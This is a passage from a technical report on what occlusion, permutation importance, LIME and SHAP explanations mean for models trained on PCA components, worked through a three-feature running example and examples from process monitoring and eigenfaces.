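# Perturbation-based explanations after dimensionality reduction: what occlusion, permutation importance and LIME mean when features are mixed

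## Explaining predictions by changing inputs, and how PCA mixes those inputs

Perturbation-based explanation techniques are used to find out which inputs a trained machine-learning model depends on. An analyst changes part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. The analyst only needs to be able to query the model, not inspect its internals, so the same technique works on a neural network and on a decision tree. Occlusion, permutation importance and LIME are among the best-known of these techniques.

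Perturbation-based explanations are easiest to interpret when the model's inputs are things a person can name, such as a patient's age or a patch of an image. Principal component analysis (PCA), a common step in preparing data, replaces the measured quantities with weighted sums of them, so a model trained on the sums has no input that stands for age alone. For this reason, Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization*, consider perturbation methods less interpretable after PCA. In this report, an "original feature" is a measured input before any mixing, and a "component" is a weighted sum that the model receives instead.

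A small dataset with three original features can show most of what happens when PCA mixes features. Each feature is standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. Features x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.8, as two overlapping measurements of body size might, and x3 is uncorrelated with both. The target is y = 2x1 + x3, without noise. A linear regression model h, fitted to the three original features, recovers this rule exactly and predicts 4 for the input x = (1.5, 0.5, 1).

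### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion to test whether an image classifier locates the object in a picture or relies on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the face was hidden but a ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

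The same procedure works for any kind of data. The analyst chooses a baseline value to stand in for the occluded feature, then computes the prediction before and after the replacement, leaving the other features unchanged. The score is the original prediction minus the altered one. Explaining one prediction from d features takes d + 1 runs of the model (Covert and Lee, 2022, *Feature importance explanations*). For a linear model with weight w_j on feature j and baseline b_j, the score is w_j(x_j − b_j). With the mean as baseline, the scores for model h are therefore 3 for x1, 0 for x2 and 1 for x3. These scores describe only this input. For someone whose x1 equals the mean, x1 would score 0 even though its weight is 2.

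The explanation depends heavily on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common choices, including zero, the population mean, random draws from the training data and structured references such as a blurred image. Zero is the mean for standardized features, but for age in years, a zero baseline compares an adult with a newborn. The altered input may also resemble nothing in the training data. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) warns that the prediction may then change because the input is strange rather than because the occluded part was relevant.

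### Permutation importance

Occlusion explains a single prediction, whereas permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy over a whole dataset depends on one input. Breiman devised it in *Random Forests* (2001) for ensembles of decision trees, each fitted to a random sample of the data. For each tree, Breiman took the examples left out of its sample, shuffled one variable's values among them, and used the tree to classify them. The variable's importance was the resulting percentage rise in the forest's misclassification rate. One test dataset held the yes-or-no votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues, which the forest used to predict each member's party. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest given only that vote misclassified 4.3% of test cases, about the same as one given all 16.

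Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the measure to any model. They replace one variable's value with its value from an independent observation, keep the target and the other variables unchanged, and divide the model's expected loss on these altered cases by its expected loss on unaltered ones. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the variable, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the variable doubles the loss. The ratio can also fall below 1, for instance when a model has the sign of a relationship wrong and does better once the variable is scrambled.

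Analysts also report the difference between the two losses. They need it for h because h makes no errors, so the ratio would divide by zero. Shuffling x1 raises the mean squared error from 0 to 8, because each prediction is then off by twice the difference between two independent values of x1, and that difference has variance 2. Shuffling x3 raises the error to 2, and shuffling x2 leaves it at 0, even though x2 has a correlation of about 0.72 with y. Permutation importance measures what this particular model uses, so a feature can score zero even if it carries a good deal of information about the target. In *Model Interpretation*, Dandl, Biecek and colleagues recommend computing the score on data held out from training, because it depends on predictive performance, and averaging it over repeated shuffles.

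### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the model near one input with a simpler model that a person can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start by describing the input as a list of parts, each either present or absent: the words of a text, or the patches of an image. They make many copies of the input with random parts switched off and run the model on every copy. Copies close to the original get a large weight π(z), which falls off exponentially with squared distance. Then they fit a surrogate s, usually a linear model with a limited number of nonzero coefficients, by minimizing

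Σ π(z) · (f(z) − s(z′))² + a penalty on complexity,

where z is a perturbed copy in the form the model takes and z′ is the matching list of ones and zeros. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation.

If switching a feature off means setting it to its mean, the prediction of h for any perturbed copy of the example input is 3 times the indicator for x1 plus the indicator for x3. An unpenalized linear surrogate fits this perfectly and returns 3, 0 and 1, the occlusion scores. A surrogate fitted to the features' numerical values instead of their presence or absence would return 2, 0 and 1, the slopes of h. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) write in *Explaining by Removing* that LIME's standard software for tables, by default, sorts each continuous feature into quantile bins and replaces a removed value with a draw from a different bin. They argue that this does not fully remove the feature,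 because the replacement still depends on the original value.

The surrogate is not guaranteed to approximate the model well. Dandl and colleagues explain a credit model that gave one applicant a 60.1% probability of being a good risk. Their local surrogate gave 64.5%, and across the applicant and their nine nearest neighbours, the two models' predictions differed by 0.112 on average. Dandl and colleagues judged this close enough to interpret the surrogate's coefficients.

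LIME can explain a prediction using features other than the model's inputs, and this bears directly on PCA. For example, a text classifier may use numerical word embeddings while its explanation lists words, provided there is a way to convert each perturbed list of words back into embeddings. The choice of features also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a list of present and absent patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned images as retro, because the tone does not belong to any particular patch.

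### Shapley values and SHAP

Occlusion removes one input while all the others stay in place, and this can miss inputs that duplicate each other. Suppose a model raises an alarm when a patient has either of two symptoms. For a patient with both, removing either one changes nothing, and both get a score of 0. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, avoid this by averaging over every order in which the features could be added. Let v(S) be the prediction when only the features in the set S are available. The Shapley value of feature j is

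φ_j = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S with j) − v(S)],

summed over all sets S that leave out j. Each symptom now gets half of the credit.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on this formula. SHAP defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the known feature values, and the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Conditional expectations are hard to compute, so common implementations sample the missing features independently of the known ones. For a linear model, this shortcut gives feature j the score w_j(x_j − E[x_j]), and the scores for h are again 3, 0 and 1.

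The shortcut matters when features are correlated. Suppose the three features are jointly normal. Someone who knows only that x2 = 0.5 expects x1 to be 0.4, and so expects h to predict 0.8. Feature x2 therefore gets a credit of 0.8 in the half of the orderings where it comes before x1, and nothing in the other half. The conditional scores are 2.6, 0.4 and 1, so x2 gets a score of 0.4 even though it has no weight in the model and no projection has been applied.

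### Principal component analysis

PCA creates new uncorrelated variables that successively maximize variance (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*). The analyst first centres the data by subtracting each feature's mean (μ is the vector of these means), and usually also rescales each feature to variance 1 so that the choice of units does not determine the result. The analyst then computes the covariance matrix, whose entries record how each pair of features varies together. Its eigenvectors are the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction along which the data vary most. Each later eigenvector is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones.

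The entries of an eigenvector are called loadings, and loading w_jm is the weight of original feature j in component m. PCA keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix W and computes the components z = Wᵀ(x − μ). The sum of these k eigenvalues divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues is the share of variance retained. Mapping z back to the original features gives the reconstruction μ + Wz, which is the closest point to x that the k components can express. Information along the discarded components is lost, so inputs that differ only along those components have the same z.

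People apply PCA before a model partly to reduce the computation needed for training, the motive given in *Predicting wildfires in Algerian forests using machine learning models*. The reduction can be large when measurements overlap. According to *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, it is not unusual for two components to capture over 95% of the variance. Dropping low-variance directions can also remove noise. Nguyen and colleagues argue that PCA helps when training neural networks, because correlated inputs make the loss surface steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, which slows gradient descent. They prove that, for a single-layer linear network, PCA never worsens the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest.

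All this assumes that the directions in which the inputs vary most are also the ones that matter for the task. PCA does not use the target, so its output cannot show whether this is true.

### The running example after projection

The covariance matrix of the three features has ones on the diagonal, 0.8 between x1 and x2, and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvectors give these components:

| Component | Variance | Status |
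|---|---|---|
| z1 = (x1 + x2)/√2 | 1.8 | retained |
| z2 = x3 | 1 | retained |
| (x1 − x2)/√2 | 0.2 | discarded |

With two components, PCA keeps 2.8 of the total variance of 3, or 93%, which is comfortably enough by the usual standards. The condition number for linear regression also falls from 9 to 1.8.

Now fit a linear model g to z1 and z2 by least squares. Because the components are uncorrelated, each coefficient is simply the component's covariance with y divided by its variance. For z1 the covariance is 2(1 + 0.8)/√2 = 3.6/√2, and dividing by 1.8 gives √2. For z2 both numbers are 1. So g(z) = √2·z1 + z2, and writing the components out in original features gives the pipeline, the projection and the trained model taken together as one function:

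f(x) = g(Wᵀ(x − μ)) = x1 + x2 + x3.

The target does not depend on x2, but the pipeline gives x2 the same weight as x1. Written in components, the target is y = √2·z1 + z2 + √2·(x1 − x2)/√2. The model g is fitted correctly, with the right coefficients on the components it receives, but it lacks the last term, the only one that distinguishes x1 from x2. For the input (1.5, 0.5, 1), the reconstruction is (1, 1, 1), with x1 and x2 both replaced by their average, and the pipeline predicts 3 when the true value is 4.

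The accuracy figures would not raise much suspicion either. The error, x1 − x2, has variance 0.4, while y has variance 5, so the pipeline still explains 92% of the variance in y. An explanation that reports a dependence on x2 describes the pipeline correctly, even though the process that generated y does not depend on x2. Any score computed for f has to be judged against f rather than against that process.

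### Where the change goes in, and what the explanation is for

An analyst can perturb the data before or after the projection. Perturbing before it means changing an original feature, projecting the altered input and running g on the result. This changes every component in which the feature has a nonzero loading. In the example input, setting x1 to 0 lowers z1 from 1.41 to 0.71 and also changes the discarded component, which g never receives. Perturbing after the projection means changing a component and running g directly. Setting z1 to 0 changes the reconstruction from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 1), so x1 and x2 change together. Different inputs can also have the same component values. For example, (1.5, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1.5, 1) have the same z1 and z2, so they get the same prediction.

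It also matters whether the PCA projection is part of the model or only part of the explanation. It is part of the model when an analyst wants to explain a model trained on components in terms of the original features, as when a doctor asks which laboratory value drove a risk score. Anything the projection discards then cannot affect the prediction. In other cases, the model was trained on original features, such as pixels, that are too numerous or too entangled to discuss one by one, and the analyst uses components only to explain it. The analyst perturbs component values and has to turn them back into a full input before each run, but the prediction can still depend on directions that the chosen components leave out.

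## Occluding an original feature before the projection

An analyst can explain a model trained on components in terms of the original features by perturbing those features before the projection. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) does this with a different preprocessing step, which turns categories such as occupation into columns of ones and zeros. Perturbing those columns separately could give a person two occupations. Changing the occupation before the preprocessing avoids this, and each score then belongs to a named feature. The procedure is the same with PCA.

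Perturbing a feature before the projection also keeps its original units. If x1 is body weight, with a standard deviation of 12 kg, an analyst can lower it by 6 kg, which is 0.5 on the standardized scale, and report that the prediction of the pipeline f = x1 + x2 + x3 falls by 0.5. *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine* (2024) argues that components, by contrast, have no units, so even a component with a high score is hard to interpret.

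### How a change in one feature reaches the model

Component m is the sum z_m = Σ_j w_jm(x_j − μ_j). If feature j changes by δ and the others stay fixed, one term in the sum changes, and the component moves by

Δz_m = δ · w_jm.

Setting the feature to its mean removes its term from every component.

Some of the change usually falls along the discarded components. The full set of d eigenvectors only rotates the data, so the squared changes in all d components add up to δ². The k retained components receive

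Σ_m (δ · w_jm)² = δ² · h_j, where h_j = Σ_m w_jm² over the retained components.

The share h_j lies between 0 and 1, and the model never receives the remaining 1 − h_j. The shares of all the features add up to k, so the average share is k/d. In the running example, x1 and x2 each have a share of 1/2, and x3 has a share of 1.

A feature with a small share can still have a large occlusion score, because a model can respond steeply to a small change in its inputs. Only a share of 0 guarantees a score of 0. If the analyst had kept only z1, x3 would have a share of 0 and would score 0 for every input, even though the target depends on x3. If the analyst had kept all three components, every share would be 1 and the projection would lose no information.

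The same algebra shows which other changes have an identical effect on the model. Let P = WWᵀ, with entries P_ij = Σ_m w_im·w_jm, and let e_j be the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The columns of W have length 1 and are at right angles, so WᵀW is the identity matrix and WᵀP = Wᵀ. The changes δe_j and δPe_j then produce the same component values, and

f(x + δe_j) = f(x + δPe_j).

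The model responds exactly as if every feature i had moved by δ·P_ij, whether g is a neural network, a decision tree or any other model. Feature j itself appears to move by only δ·h_j, since P_jj = h_j.

In the running example, the equivalent changes are:

| | x1 changes by 1 | x2 changes by 1 | x3 changes by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent change in x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Equivalent change in x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
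| Equivalent change in x3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Lowering x1 by 1 has the same effect on the prediction as lowering x1 and x2 by 0.5 each. Starting from (1.5, 0.5, 1), the first change gives (0.5, 0.5, 1) and the second gives (1, 0, 1). Both inputs have z1 = 0.71 and z2 = 1, so the prediction falls from 3 to 2 in either case. The target, 2x1 + x3, falls by 2 when x1 alone falls by 1. With the mean as baseline, the occlusion scores for x1, x2 and x3 are 1.5, 0.5 and 1 for the pipeline, compared with 3, 0 and 1 for the model h trained on the original features.

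A theorem by Nguyen and colleagues conflicts with this result. They state that when a network's first layer multiplies the input by Wᵀ, input noise η keeps its length, ‖Wᵀη‖ = ‖η‖. With fewer components than features, this is true only of noise that lies entirely along the retained components. A change of 1 in x1 has length 0.71 after projection, and noise of equal variance in all d features keeps k/d of its squared length on average. Their upper bound on the noise in the network's output still holds, because it requires only that the projection never lengthens η.

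### Whether the perturbation changes the PCA

Nguyen and colleagues also argue that perturbing the original features "directly affects the SVD" of the input. The SVD (singular value decomposition) is a matrix factorization that software can use to compute the components. If W changed with every perturbation, component m would no longer change by δ·w_jm, and an occlusion score would mix the model's response with a change in what its inputs mean.

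W stays fixed in a deployed pipeline. The *PCA* documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, describes fitting and applying the projection as separate operations. Fitting estimates μ and W from the training data. Occlusion needs only the other operation, which projects new data onto the components already found. Nguyen and colleagues themselves note that PCA preprocessing requires keeping the transformation matrix and applying it at inference. They also give the derivative of the components with respect to the input as Wᵀ, which is correct only if W is constant.

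The claim does hold if the analyst refits PCA to the altered data. Suppose the analyst sets x1 to its mean throughout the running example's dataset before refitting. Feature x1 no longer varies, so the two retained components now span x2 and x3. These features have equal variances, so PCA may return the components in either order, with either sign, or rotated. The output of the old model g would then depend on which pair the software happened to return. It would be √2·x2 + x3 for one pair and x2 + √2·x3 for another.

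Refitting PCA therefore makes sense only if the analyst also retrains the model. Because 0.8·x2 is the best linear estimate of x1, the retrained model learns 1.6·x2 + x3. Its mean squared error is 1.44, which measures how well the target can be predicted without x1. To measure how badly the existing pipeline performs without x1, the analyst can instead hold x1 at its mean, which raises the error from 0.4 to 1.8.

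*Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026) makes the same distinction between ablation, which removes inputs and retrains, and SHAP, which explains a fixed model. Shapley values can be computed either way. According to *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), one version retrains the classifier on every subset of the features, while common implementations keep the original classifier and perturb its inputs. A doctor who asks why a patient received a risk score needs an explanation of the fixed pipeline, because that pipeline produced the score.

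Altered inputs can be unrealistic even when W is fixed, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that permuting dependent features can be highly misleading. However, the projection can remove some of what makes an input unusual before it reaches the model. Setting x1 to 0 in the input (2, 2, 0) puts the difference between x1 and x2 more than three standard deviations from its mean, so model h has to predict for a very unusual input. Model g receives z1 = 1.41, about one standard deviation from the mean, because the unusual part of the input lies along the discarded component.

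### Telling mixed features apart

Occlusion before the projection correctly measures how the output responds to a feature. After PCA, however, the score may not be evidence that the model learned to rely on that feature rather than on others that vary with it, although people often read it that way. In the running example, x1 and x2 have identical loadings, so moving either by δ gives g the same input. Any model trained on these components must therefore respond equally to both, whatever the target. The scores of 1.5 and 0.5 differ only because x1 is three times as far from its mean as x2 in this input.

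For a linear target, the effect on the learned weights has a simple form. If the target gives the features weights a, least squares on the components learns the coefficients Wᵀa, and the pipeline's weights on the original features are WWᵀa = Pa. Here a = (2, 0, 1) becomes (1, 1, 1). Other targets lead to the same pipeline:

| Target | Occlusion scores, model of original features | Occlusion scores, pipeline |
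|---|---|---|
| 2x1 + x3 | 3, 0, 1 | 1.5, 0.5, 1 |
| 2x2 + x3 | 0, 1, 1 | 1.5, 0.5, 1 |
| x1 + x2 + x3 | 1.5, 0.5, 1 | 1.5, 0.5, 1 |

All the scores are for the input (1.5, 0.5, 1). Someone who sees only the pipeline's scores cannot tell whether the target depends on x1, on x2 or on both.

An analyst can check for this problem from the loadings alone. If feature i rises by δ and feature j falls by δ, the squared length of the change is 2δ², of which δ²(h_i + h_j − 2P_ij) reaches the model. For x1 and x2 the result is 0, so the pipeline cannot distinguish them. For x1 and x3 it is 1.5δ², or three quarters of the change. When the result is close to 0, a difference between the two features' scores is weak evidence about which one matters to the target.

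Moving such features together gives a more useful answer. Lowering x1 and x2 by 1 each lowers both the prediction and the value of the target's formula by 2. The whole change reaches the model because the features' effects on z1 add up, even though each has a share of only 1/2 when it moves alone. Setting both features to their means in the example input, however, lowers the prediction by 2 but the formula's value by 3, because it also removes the difference between x1 and x2, which does not affect the prediction.

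### Smearing in process monitoring

Engineers who monitor chemical plants have studied the same mixing under the name "smearing". They fit PCA to sensor readings from normal operation and raise an alarm when a new set of readings lies too far from its reconstruction. A contribution plot then shows the square of each sensor's residual, which is the difference between its reading and the reconstructed value, and the engineers hope that the faulty sensor has the largest. Westerhuis (2000) described how residuals smear out over different variables.

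Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, traced the effect to the loadings. In the notation used here, the residual of sensor i is

(1 − h_i)x_i − Σ P_ij·x_j, summed over the other sensors j.

A fault in sensor j thus enters the residual of every sensor i for which P_ij is not zero. They concluded that the amount of smearing depends on how many components the engineer keeps and tends to be greater between correlated variables.

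A sensor that is working properly can even have the largest residual, as Alcala and Qin (2008) showed in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*. Suppose there are three sensors and one discarded component, with loadings 6/7, 3/7 and 2/7. If only the third sensor's reading changes, the residuals are proportional to these loadings, and the first sensor's squared residual is nine times the third's. In simulations of a six-sensor process, Alcala and Qin found that the largest squared residual identified the faulty sensor for 78.3% of the faults that the residual alarm detected. Dividing each squared residual by 1 − h_i raised this to 90.9%. With two faulty sensors, Van den Kerkhof and colleagues report a success rate of at most 7% for the squared residuals, and comparing the standardized readings worked better.

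Occlusion identifies the source of a change more reliably than a contribution plot because the analyst chooses which feature to change. With a contribution plot, a plant engineer has to infer the faulty sensor from residuals that the projection has already mixed. An analyst who occludes x1 knows that any change in the prediction came from x1. Smearing affects only the question of whether the model could have distinguished x1 from x2.

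### Covering part of a face

Images show the mixing on a larger scale. When PCA is applied to photographs of faces, the original features are pixels, and each eigenvector can be displayed as a picture called an eigenface. An eigenface usually has nonzero loadings across the whole frame. If an analyst covers a patch with baseline values b_j, component m changes by

Σ (b_j − x_j) · w_jm, summed over the pixels in the patch.

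Covering the mouth therefore changes practically every component, including those that help to reconstruct the eyes.

Leonardis and Bischof (2000), in *Robust Recognition Using Eigenimages*, derived this result for pixels set to zero and showed that the error spreads over the whole reconstruction. A single pixel with an extreme enough value can shift the components by any amount. They tested the consequences on images of 20 objects, each photographed from many angles. With half of each image covered, a standard classifier using the projected components recognized only 12% of the objects.

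They raised this to 66% by changing how the system computes the component values. Their method fits the values to a random set of pixels instead of projecting the full image, then drops the pixels with the largest errors and fits again. It repeats this from several random starts and favours solutions that explain many pixels with little error. Covered pixels tend to fit badly, so the method usually drops them.

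An occlusion explanation measures the effect of a covered patch, which is treated in recognition as an error to remove. The robust system is a different pipeline from the standard one, so its occlusion scores would differ, and each set of scores could correctly describe its own system.

Leonardis and Bischof also found that large changes in the components do not always change the final estimate. When they estimated an object's orientation with the standard method, covering 10% of the image caused considerable errors in the components, but the median orientation error was 0°. It rose to 5° with 30% covered and 95° with 40% covered. An analyst who records only a classifier's final label could therefore give a patch a score of 0 even though covering it shifted every component. Recording the class probability, as Zeiler and Fergus did, makes smaller effects visible.

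scikit-learn's *Faces recognition example using eigenfaces and SVMs* gives a sense of how much a typical eigenface classifier discards. It reduces 1,850 pixels to 150 components, fitted on 966 training faces, and trains a support vector machine to name one of seven politicians. The classifier is right for 84% of 322 test faces. The average share h_j is 150/1,850, or about 8%, so most of a change in a typical single pixel never reaches the classifier. The part that does reach it corresponds to a change spread across the picture. Because P² = P, the squared equivalent changes in all the pixels add up to δ²·h_j, of which the pixel itself accounts for δ²·h_j². For a pixel with an average share, 92% of the squared equivalent change lies in other pixels.

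A patch can retain a much larger share than a single pixel, because neighbouring pixels often have similar loadings and their effects add up, as those of x1 and x2 do. The scikit-learn example also whitens the components, dividing each by its standard deviation. A feature change then moves component m by δ·w_jm/√λ_m, where λ_m is the component's variance, so low-variance components move more than they would without whitening. The changes δe_j and δPe_j are still equivalent, because rescaling the components does not affect which inputs have the same component values.

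An occlusion map that peaks at the mouth shows that the mouth pixels influence such a classifier's output. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier recognizes mouths, because a faint pattern of changes across the whole face would have produced the same components and prediction. Representations built from facial parts reduce this ambiguity, since covering one region changes fewer of the model's inputs. *A survey of face recognition techniques under occlusion* (2020) reports that one such representation could outperform PCA on partly covered faces.

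## Occluding a component after the projection

Perturbing after the projection takes less work because the analyst replaces a component value and runs g directly. Every component has a mean of 0, so 0 is the usual baseline. Explaining one prediction takes k + 1 runs instead of d + 1, or 151 instead of 1,851 for the eigenface classifier. For the input (1.5, 0.5, 1), setting z1 to 0 lowers the prediction from 3 to 1, and setting z2 to 0 lowers it to 2, so the scores are 2 and 1.

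These scores describe g exactly. A doctor or an engineer, however, usually wants to know what they mean for the measured quantities.

### From one component to all the features

Changing component m by δ changes the reconstruction μ + Wz by δ·w_m, where w_m is the component's column of loadings. Reconstructed feature j therefore changes by δ·w_jm. All the features with nonzero loadings on the component change together, in proportion to their loadings.

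For the input (1, 1, 0), z1 = √2 and the pipeline predicts 2. The loadings of z1 are 1/√2 on x1, 1/√2 on x2 and 0 on x3. Setting z1 to its mean lowers it by √2, which lowers the reconstructed x1 and x2 by 1 each and the prediction by 2.

Other feature changes have the same effect on the model, because the analyst can add any movement along the discarded components. All three changes below lower z1 by √2 and leave z2 alone:

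| Change in x1, x2, x3 | Change in prediction | Change in 2x1 + x3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 0 | −2 | −2 |
| −2, 0, 0 | −2 | −4 |
| 0, −2, 0 | −2 | 0 |

The change in the reconstruction is the shortest of these, since any movement along a discarded component is at right angles to w_m and only adds length. Being the shortest is not enough reason to expect this change in real data.

For normally distributed data it is the expected change. Steinberger and Leeb (2014), in *On conditional moments of high-dimensional random vectors given lower-dimensional projections*, give the mean of a normal vector x when only a projection of it is known. With W as the projection and Σ as the covariance matrix, the formula is

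E[x | z] = μ + ΣW(WᵀΣW)⁻¹z.

The columns of W are eigenvectors, so ΣW = WΛ, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the component variances. Then WᵀΣW = Λ, and the formula reduces to the reconstruction, μ + Wz. If the running example's features are jointly normal, inputs with z1 lower by √2 and the same z2 have x1 and x2 each lower by 1 on average. Individual inputs vary around that average because the difference x1 − x2 has variance 0.4 at every value of z1.

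*The linearity condition and adaptive estimation in single-index regressions* (2010) notes that the result also holds for elliptical distributions, a wider family that includes the normal. It can fail badly outside that family. Suppose a feature u is standard normal and a second feature is v = (u² − 1)/2. The two are uncorrelated and u has the larger variance, so PCA on the unscaled data returns u as the first component. If the analyst keeps only that component and lowers it from 2 to 0, v stays at 0 in the reconstruction, whereas in the data v falls from 1.5 to −0.5 as u goes from 2 to 0.

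Steinberger and Leeb prove that the formula is approximately right for many non-normal distributions when the number of components is small compared with the logarithm of the number of features. The eigenface classifier is far from meeting this condition, since it uses 150 components and the logarithm of its 1,850 pixels is about 7.5. The theorem also covers only most projections, and PCA's may be an exception because PCA chooses it from the data. Plotting the features against the component is a more direct check.

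The loadings can translate a component change into feature changes only because PCA uses the same numbers to compute the component from the features and to describe how the features change with it. For other projections, the two sets of numbers can differ. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two recording channels. One channel picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first, with weights of 1 and −1, isolates the brain signal. But when the brain signal rises, only the first channel changes, so reading the weights as feature changes would wrongly imply that the second channel falls.

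### Effects that cancel inside a component

At the input (1, −1, 0), the contributions of x1 and x2 to z1 cancel, so z1 is already at its mean of 0. Occluding it changes nothing, and it scores 0. z2 is also 0 and scores 0. However, occluding x1 changes the pipeline's output by −1, and occluding x2 changes it by +1.

No rule for splitting component scores among features can recover these effects. The inputs (0, 0, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (2, −2, 0) all have component scores of 0 and 0, but their feature effects are 0 and 0 for the first, −1 and +1 for the second, and −2 and +2 for the third. A rule that starts from the component scores and the loadings has to give the same answer for all three. Dividing a component's score by its value would normally give the slope of a linear g, but here it gives 0/0.

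Nguyen and colleagues say that mapping component results back to features is inaccurate because PCA discards variance and the projection is "not fully invertible". Discarded variance does cause trouble, but the cancellation occurs even without it. Suppose the target is x1 + x2 + x3 and the analyst keeps all three components, so that the projection is invertible and discards nothing. The model learns a coefficient of 0 for the third component, (x1 − x2)/√2. At (1, −1, 0), occluding any one component leaves the output unchanged, but occluding x1 changes it by −1 and occluding x2 changes it by +1.

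Complete cancellation of this size is rare in the running example because x1 and x2 seldom differ by as much as 2, but partial cancellation is common. If the features are jointly normal, x1 and x2 lie on opposite sides of their means in about one in five inputs, and the score of z1 is then smaller in magnitude than the larger of the two feature scores.

### Units and signs

Components often add up quantities measured in different units. Guerra-Urzola, Van Deun and colleagues (2021), in *A Guide for Sparse PCA*, write that such a combination "does not have a definite meaning". Jolliffe and Cadima point out that the choice of units can also change the component itself. Suppose x1 is body weight, with a standard deviation of 12 kg, and x2 is waist circumference, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Without rescaling, PCA gives a first component with loadings of 0.78 on weight and 0.62 on waist.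 Recording the waist in metres changes the loadings to almost exactly 1 and 0.007. The component is then practically body weight, so a model that receives only this component barely responds to waist circumference.

Standardizing the features removes this dependence on units. The component then combines features measured in standard deviations, and the analyst can convert a change in it back into the original units. In the running example, lowering z1 by √2 corresponds to lowering weight by 12 kg and waist by 10 cm together. This statement is clear, but it describes a joint change and assigns no separate effect to either measurement. With fifty features, it would have to list fifty changes.

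The sign of a component is arbitrary, because an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector. In *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition* (Bro, Acar and Kolda, 2007), two standard MATLAB routines gave opposite signs to the first three directions of the same small matrix. Bro and colleagues also computed eigenfaces twice, each time from a random 200 of 265 photographs. The second eigenface from one run came out as the photographic negative of the second eigenface from the other.

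Flipping the sign of a component does not change its occlusion score if the baseline is the mean and the analyst retrains the model. For a linear g, retraining changes the coefficient of z1 from √2 to −√2. With any other fixed baseline, such as 1, the score can change. Whatever the baseline, the flip reverses statements about the direction of the component's effect. *Optimisation of peptides targeting reverse transcriptase HIV-1* explains a classifier trained on 30 components and reports that the SHAP value of the third component rises steadily with the component's value. If that component had the opposite sign, an equivalent model would show the SHAP value falling.

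Bro and colleagues propose choosing the sign so that each direction points the same way as most of the data it represents. This makes results easier to compare between runs, but the choice becomes arbitrary when the data are split about equally between the two opposite directions, which can happen after centring.

### Components that rotate when PCA is refitted

When components have equal variances, PCA can return any rotation of them, as in the earlier example of refitting with x1 held at its mean. Sample variances are practically never exactly equal, so software returns one particular pair, but another sample can produce a very different one. Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, estimate how close two variances must be for this to be a concern. They compare a model in which two neighbouring variances are equal with one in which they differ, using a criterion that penalizes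 extra parameters. With 1,000 samples, the criterion selects the equal-variance model whenever the smaller variance is less than 21% below the larger. All but one of the standard datasets they tested had at least one such pair, and the pairs sometimes included the leading components.

The running example is safe by this standard, because its first two variances, 1.8 and 1, differ by 44%. If the correlation between x1 and x2 were 0.25 instead of 0.8, the variances would be 1.25, 1 and 0.75. The first two would then differ by only 20%. The same target would still give the pipeline f = x1 + x2 + x3, but the component scores would depend on how the sample happened to rotate the retained pair. For the input (1, 1, 0):

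| Rotation of the retained pair | Score of first component | Score of second component | Feature changes when the first is occluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 0 | −1, −1, 0 |
| 8° | 2.16 | −0.16 | −0.98, −0.98, −0.20 |
| 45° | 1.71 | 0.29 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.71 |

After a 45° rotation, occluding the first component moves x3 away from its mean, even though x3 was exactly at its mean in this input. In every row, the prediction is 2 and occluding the original features gives scores of 1, 1 and 0. Those scores depend on W only through P = WWᵀ, and rotating the retained components among themselves does not change P.

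The likely amount of rotation depends on whether the true variances differ. If they are equal, 45° is as likely as any other angle. If they are 1.25 and 1, the standard large-sample formula gives a typical error of about 8° with 1,000 normally distributed samples, which changes the scores only modestly. The 21% threshold may also be too strict. Szwagier and Pennec acknowledge that their criterion tends to favour models with too few parameters, and an older rule from climate research gives a threshold of 8.6%.

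They recommend interpreting the space spanned by such components instead of each component separately. For occlusion, this means setting all the components in the group to their means at once. In the example, the two components have a joint score of 2 at any rotation. Grouping does not help when a retained component and a discarded one have similar variances, because refitting can then change which information the model receives, and the scores of the original features change too.

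### Salih's case against PCA in medicine

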